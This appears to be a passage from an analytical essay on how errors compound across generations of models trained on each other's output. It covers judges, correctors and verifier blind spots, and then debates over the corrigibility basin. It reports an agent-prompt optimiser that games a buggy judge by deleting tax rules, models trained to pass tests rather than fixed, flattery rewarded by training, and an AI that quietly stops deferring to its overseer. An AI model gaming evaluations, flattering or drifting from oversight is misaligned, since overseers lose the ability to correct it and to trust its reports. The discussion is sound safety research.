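The third option is to bring g below 1.05. One possible source of gain is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. At temperature 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. If a model should be evenly split between two answers but gives one of them 52% of the time, sampling at 0.8 raises that to 52.5%. The lean grows from 2 points to 2.5, a gain of 1.25. *Mitigating Model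 Collapse through Dreaming Learning* describes training on text sampled this way as a sharpening step that ends in models whose next word is always certain. Generating the training data at temperature 1 removes this source of gain.

A judge that changes with the model can also be a source of amplification. Replacing it with a fixed judge turns the amplification into a constant push, but that push can still do damage. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses. A labelling bug made these flags look like false alarms, so an automatic procedure for improving the agent's instructions deleted the tax rules. This raised the agent's score but made its work worse. Developers should therefore check a judge against cases with known answers before training on its choices.

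None of these changes removes the error that has already built up. At an eigenvalue of 0.96, the error takes 17 generations to halve. A developer who discovers the growth late should also go back to a model from before the error became large.

### When developers train on each other's data

Model-made data can come from other companies' models, so a developer may not fully control λ or g. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. Each model has a factor that limits how much it amplifies an incoming error, and each link has a weight for how much of one model's data another uses. The network is stable near a fixed point if the matrix that combines these factors and weights has a spectral radius below 1. One strong feedback loop can break this condition, even if every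 other loop is weak.

For example, suppose one company's handover would multiply an error by 0.8 and another's would multiply it by 1.3. If both companies draw their model-made data equally from the two models, the combined eigenvalue is 1.05. The first company's errors then grow by 5% per round, although its recipe alone would have corrected them.

In an isolated chain, having people select the outputs they prefer brings the model closer to their preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) showed that with two interacting models, more selection for one can leave it less aligned in the long run, because the selection also changes the other model, whose output then returns as training data. With enough real data in each round, the pair converges to a single stable point, but that point may not be the one people wanted.

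### Supervising only the directions that need it

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 directions expand and that raising r from 0.05 to 0.25 takes the same effort in each direction. Raising r in only those ten takes a hundredth of the effort of raising it in all 1,000.

The saving depends on knowing which ten directions are expanding. If the developer finds only eight, the spectral radius is still 1.14. Fixing those eight delays the growth of the total expanding error by only about six generations, assuming the errors start out equal in all ten directions. A safer compromise is to strengthen correction in the 100 directions that look most likely to expand, which takes a tenth of the full effort and works as long as all ten are among them.

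A developer may not have to supervise every value number in an expanding direction. In the Jacobian with 0.85 on the diagonal and 0.35 off it, an error shared by both numbers grows by 20% per handover. If new outside data halve the error that each handover leaves in the first number, but have no direct effect on the second, the largest eigenvalue falls from 1.2 to 0.96, because the growth depended on each number's error adding to the other's.

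The eigendirections change too. The error that shrinks most slowly now contains about three times as much of the second number as the first, instead of equal amounts. Developers should repeat the search after every fix, since errors may no longer last longest along the old expanding direction.

### Correcting the data before reuse

Instead of adding outside data, a developer can correct the model-made data. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, analysed an ideal version of this. If p is the distribution of the model's output and p\* is that of the best possible model, the corrected data follow

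(p + γp\*) / (1 + γ),

where γ is the strength of the correction. At γ = 0 nothing changes, at γ = 1 half of the data come from the best possible model, and as γ grows the data approach p\*.

Their Theorem 4.3 extends Bertrand and colleagues' stability guarantee. Where the original theorem limits the growth of a small error to a factor ρ per handover, the corrected chain has a limit of ρ / (1 + γ). The condition on λ also becomes easier to meet:

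λ(1 + Lε/α) < (1 + γ) / (2 + γ).

The right-hand side rises from 1/2 without correction towards 1 with very strong correction, so correction can at most double the amount of model-made data the theorem permits. If the left-hand side is 0.6, ρ is 1.5 and the theorem gives no guarantee without correction. With γ = 1, the limit on growth falls to 0.75. Even with correction, the first model must start close enough to the best one, and limited data and imperfect training add errors at each handover.

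In the toy recipe, correcting the selected data divides the selection gain by 1 + γ. The direction with r = 0.05 and a gain of 1.2 then contracts when γ exceeds about 0.14. This requires replacing about an eighth of the selected data with ideal data.

Nobody has an ideal source of data, so Gillman and colleagues also tested practical substitutes. For handwritten digits, they replaced every generated image with the nearest of 16 typical images of that digit. They trained for 50 generations with 1.5 generated images for each real one. Without correction, many digits became illegible, while the corrected models kept producing clear ones.

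A harder test used a model that turns written descriptions into human movements. A physics simulator corrected each generated movement by imitating it as closely as physical laws allow, which kept feet from passing through the floor, for example. With only 64 real examples and an equal number of generated ones, the uncorrected chain deteriorated over 50 generations, while the corrected chain stayed stable and ended up competitive with a model trained only on real data.

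Uncorrected models also sometimes produced movements unrelated to the description. The corrected models avoided this, although the simulator does not check for it. Developers therefore cannot reliably tell from a corrector's purpose which errors it will reduce, and have to measure its effect in each direction.

### When the corrector has a blind spot

Suppose a corrector with γ = 1 halves errors in every direction except one, which it cannot detect. With r = 0.05, λ = 1 and a selection gain of 1.2, the eigenvalue falls from 1.14 to 0.57 in the corrected directions but stays at 1.14 in the undetected one, however strong the corrector is. The chain is still near a saddle, but nearly all measurements improve faster than before.

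A corrector can also have the wrong target. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain in which a verifier accepts or rejects each generated example based on its own estimate of the right answer, which may be wrong. In a simple statistical model, the chain converges to the verifier's estimate rather than the truth. Training can improve at first because the filter removes random errors, but the gains then level off or reverse as the verifier's bias starts to dominate. A stricter verifier makes the chain converge to the same estimate faster.

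This chain's attractor is displaced from the intended values by the verifier's own error, which can differ between directions. A blind spot is more dangerous where something else amplifies the error, because the verifier then provides no point at which the error settles.

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had a small model answer mathematics problems and a second model, the verifier, accept or reject its solutions without seeing the answer key. A teacher model replaced the rejected solutions, and the small model trained on the replacements. In one series of training rounds, the verifier's estimate of the error in the delivered answers stayed near 3%, while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. The training was making the small model worse, but no measurement that relied on the verifier showed this.

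The same verifier missed a larger share of errors from more capable models, accepting 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. A corrector that works for today's generation may therefore miss many of a more capable successor's errors. A stronger verifier missed only about 5% of errors on harder problems, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

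How missed errors are spread across directions matters as much as how many there are. If a corrector missed 55% of errors in every direction and fully corrected the rest, it would reduce a gain of 1.2 to 0.66, so errors would still shrink. If it missed all errors in one direction and none in the others, its overall miss rate might be tiny, but the gain in that direction would remain 1.2.

Rajput and colleagues compared two remedies in a simulation where the verifier had a fixed blind region. After training, 25% of delivered answers were wrong. Using four verifiers with independent blind regions reduced this to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth reduced it only to 22%, because most checks fell where the verifier already worked. Random checks are still useful for measuring the true error rate, even if they barely lower it, and a small sample with known answers is enough.

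### A model that helps correct any error

Neither targeted supervision nor specialised correctors cover directions that nobody has thought of. Christiano's corrigible agent might cover them, because it would help correct every kind of mistake, even where outside data provide no supervision.

Where r is zero and a judge has a gain of 1.2, the error shrinks only if the model removes more than a sixth of its error from the data at each handover. If it removes only a tenth, the combined gain is 1.08, so the error still grows. The mechanism also has to keep working as the models change, and critics have focused their objections on this requirement.

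In the online discussion *Any corrigibility naysayers outside of MIRI?*, a commenter called the corrigibility basin one of the more plausible and practical ideas for aligning very capable AI, but objected that training a model to be useful would conflict with training it to be corrigible. The commenter thought that an AI trained only for corrigibility would sit and do nothing, so developers would also have to train it to do useful work. Another participant replied that this did not sound like corrigibility as Max Harms defines it. If the two kinds of training do conflict, each handover pushes the model away from corrigibility, and the correcting mechanism has to overcome that push as well.

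### When testing runs out of visible problems

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025), Jeremy Gillen objects that developers learn from the problems they can see. He expects them to remove the detectable problems quickly through repeated testing and repair, then run out of evidence before they reach the most important ones.

In the shipbuilding analogy, the builders can test their cargo ship only on a lake, so preparing it for an ocean storm ten years later is mostly theoretical work. They have to estimate the greatest stress that waves could cause, calculate how strong each part must be, and allow for salt, sea life, collisions and human error. They can test the strength of individual parts, but they can only use theory to determine how much strength is enough.

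Gillen thinks AI developers lack such a theory. When they see bad behaviour, the easiest response is to train against examples of it. The behaviour disappears, but they cannot tell whether they removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test. In the second case, they have also lost the evidence that something was wrong.

One of his examples is an AI that behaves well because it seeks the approval of an overseer it imagines. If it consults this overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does, the habit works during early tests. As the AI learns more, it consults the overseer less, and eventually not at all. Tests of the early AI's behaviour might not show the flaw, and the AI might not know about it either, in which case a willingness to report problems would be little help.

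A flaw like this also limits what a measured Jacobian can establish. The eigenvalue for errors in obedience might be 0.8 while the models know less than their overseers, and above 1 once they know more. An experiment with paired lineages of early models would correctly show that errors shrink, but the result would not apply to the later models, for which it matters most.

Gillen grants that better tools would improve the odds. Developers could look inside models for problems that do not show in behaviour and learn to predict how a change in training data affects behaviour elsewhere. He expects these gains to level off quickly once the obvious problems are gone. In the one good outcome he foresees, engineers or their AI assistants recognise that they cannot find and fix problems well enough. They then push for a pause and for AI designs whose beliefs and goals people can read and verify.

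Several commenters questioned how sudden the failure would be. One asked why an AI could not notice a problem as it began and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen agreed that this could happen in some cases, but thought many changes would be too quick, because people often realise all at once that they no longer endorse a habit. Another commenter compared the process to losing religious faith, which usually happens in stages as suspicions grow. Gillen accepted the comparison. The developers would be like a pastor who tries to catch doubts early and redirect them, which sometimes works.

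Roger Dearnaley argued that the AI could do more of the correction itself as it became more capable. People and AI together would only need to make more progress than they lost at each step. Gillen replied that he was worried about people's ability to change course, not the amount of work. An AI has no reason to help remove a flaw that it would still endorse after careful thought.

Another reply was that shipbuilders could put bolted joints in warm seawater, produce ten years of corrosion in about a month, and then test their strength. For a chain of models, the closest equivalent is to run many generations of small, cheap models with errors added on purpose. This partly answers Gillen, because it produces evidence about how errors grow before any natural error becomes visible. But shipbuilders already know that bolts rust, whereas small models may not fail in the same ways as large ones,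 as Abdel Sadek and colleagues found with the Qwen3 models.

### Close in corrigibility, far apart in design

In *0. CAST*, Max Harms proposed that developers make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He expected almost corrigible AIs to help people make them fully corrigible. In 2025, partly through discussions with Gillen, he concluded that the basin metaphor makes this look easier than it is. He still considers corrigibility a promising goal.

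Harms's main point is that two AIs can be close in how corrigible they are but very different in design, and that a small change to an AI's design can greatly change how corrigible it is. He imagines that neural networks can become nearly corrigible but never perfectly so. The last step would then require a different kind of AI, built almost from scratch, even though the network seemed close to the goal. A redesign that large could easily take the chain out of the basin.

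This weakens the linear rule as well as the metaphor, because the rule assumes that every handover works the same way. If removing an error of 0.01 requires a new architecture, the next handover follows a different map, and earlier measurements are of little use for predicting it. The redesign could also introduce a larger error in another direction.

Harms also withdrew his proposed mathematical definition of corrigibility. He found that an AI maximising it could have reason to ruin the universe, a flaw that earlier readers had apparently missed. Byrnes wanted a reliable measure of corrigibility, and this attempt shows that a plausible measure can fail badly.

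One commenter thought the point about distance was not decisive, since developers might get by with small updates and would have to take care to land in the basin again after a larger change. The commenter was more worried about flattery. If flattery earns slightly more reward than corrigible behaviour, training could strengthen it, and a more flattering AI might become better at earning reward that way. Flattery would then be an expanding direction inside the supposed basin.

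Peter McCluskey thinks a better metaphor would show a weaker and less reliable advantage, but still an important one. He sees the loss of visible problems as a criticism of present methods for training and checking AI, not of corrigibility as a goal. He is also more optimistic than Harms that some current methods will generalise well enough for people to hand the remaining problems to more capable AIs.

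The objections show that a general willingness to be corrected is not enough to establish that every direction contracts. That willingness could reduce the number of directions that need separate attention, but a developer would still have to test whether it works on errors that the model has not been trained to report. The objections do not show that errors in corrigibility grow, and neither side has measured an eigenvalue.

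### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who has to judge a chain should ask first for a list of the directions that the developer tested and how the developer chose them. The list should include some that came from random changes, and not only known failures. For each direction, the developer should report the supervision ratio and the growth per handover, with its uncertainty. An invented extract might look like this:

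| Direction | Reason for testing | Supervision ratio | Growth factor (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of frustrated customers | Existing benchmark | 4 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Reporting its own mistakes | Little outside data | 0.05 | 1.05–1.23 |
| Mixture found by random changes | Paired lineages | Unknown | 0.90–1.10 |

Errors in the second direction are growing, even though the average growth factor of about 0.8 looks safe. The results for the third direction are inconclusive. The lowest supervision ratio the developer found is especially important because it shows how little selection gain the chain could tolerate.

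The reviewer should also ask who or what checked the results. If the same model corrects the training data and measures the remaining errors, any errors it can't recognize will stay in the data and go uncounted. People or independent tools should check some of the cases used as evidence, and the developer should repeat the tests after each change to the recipe.

Before the chain starts, the developer should set a rule for when to stop it. Suppose the largest acceptable error is 0.1, and test results arrive two handovers late. If errors in a direction can grow by up to 23% per handover, the chain has to stop once the measured error reaches 0.1 / 1.23², or about 0.066.

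When the size of the error is unknown, the rule can use the growth factor instead, but it has to allow for chance. If each of 200 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be about ten false alarms even when nothing is growing. The developer could pause the chain at the first alarm, repeat the test with new training runs, and resume only if the growth does not reappear. Otherwise, the developer should return to the last model from before the growth and change the recipe.
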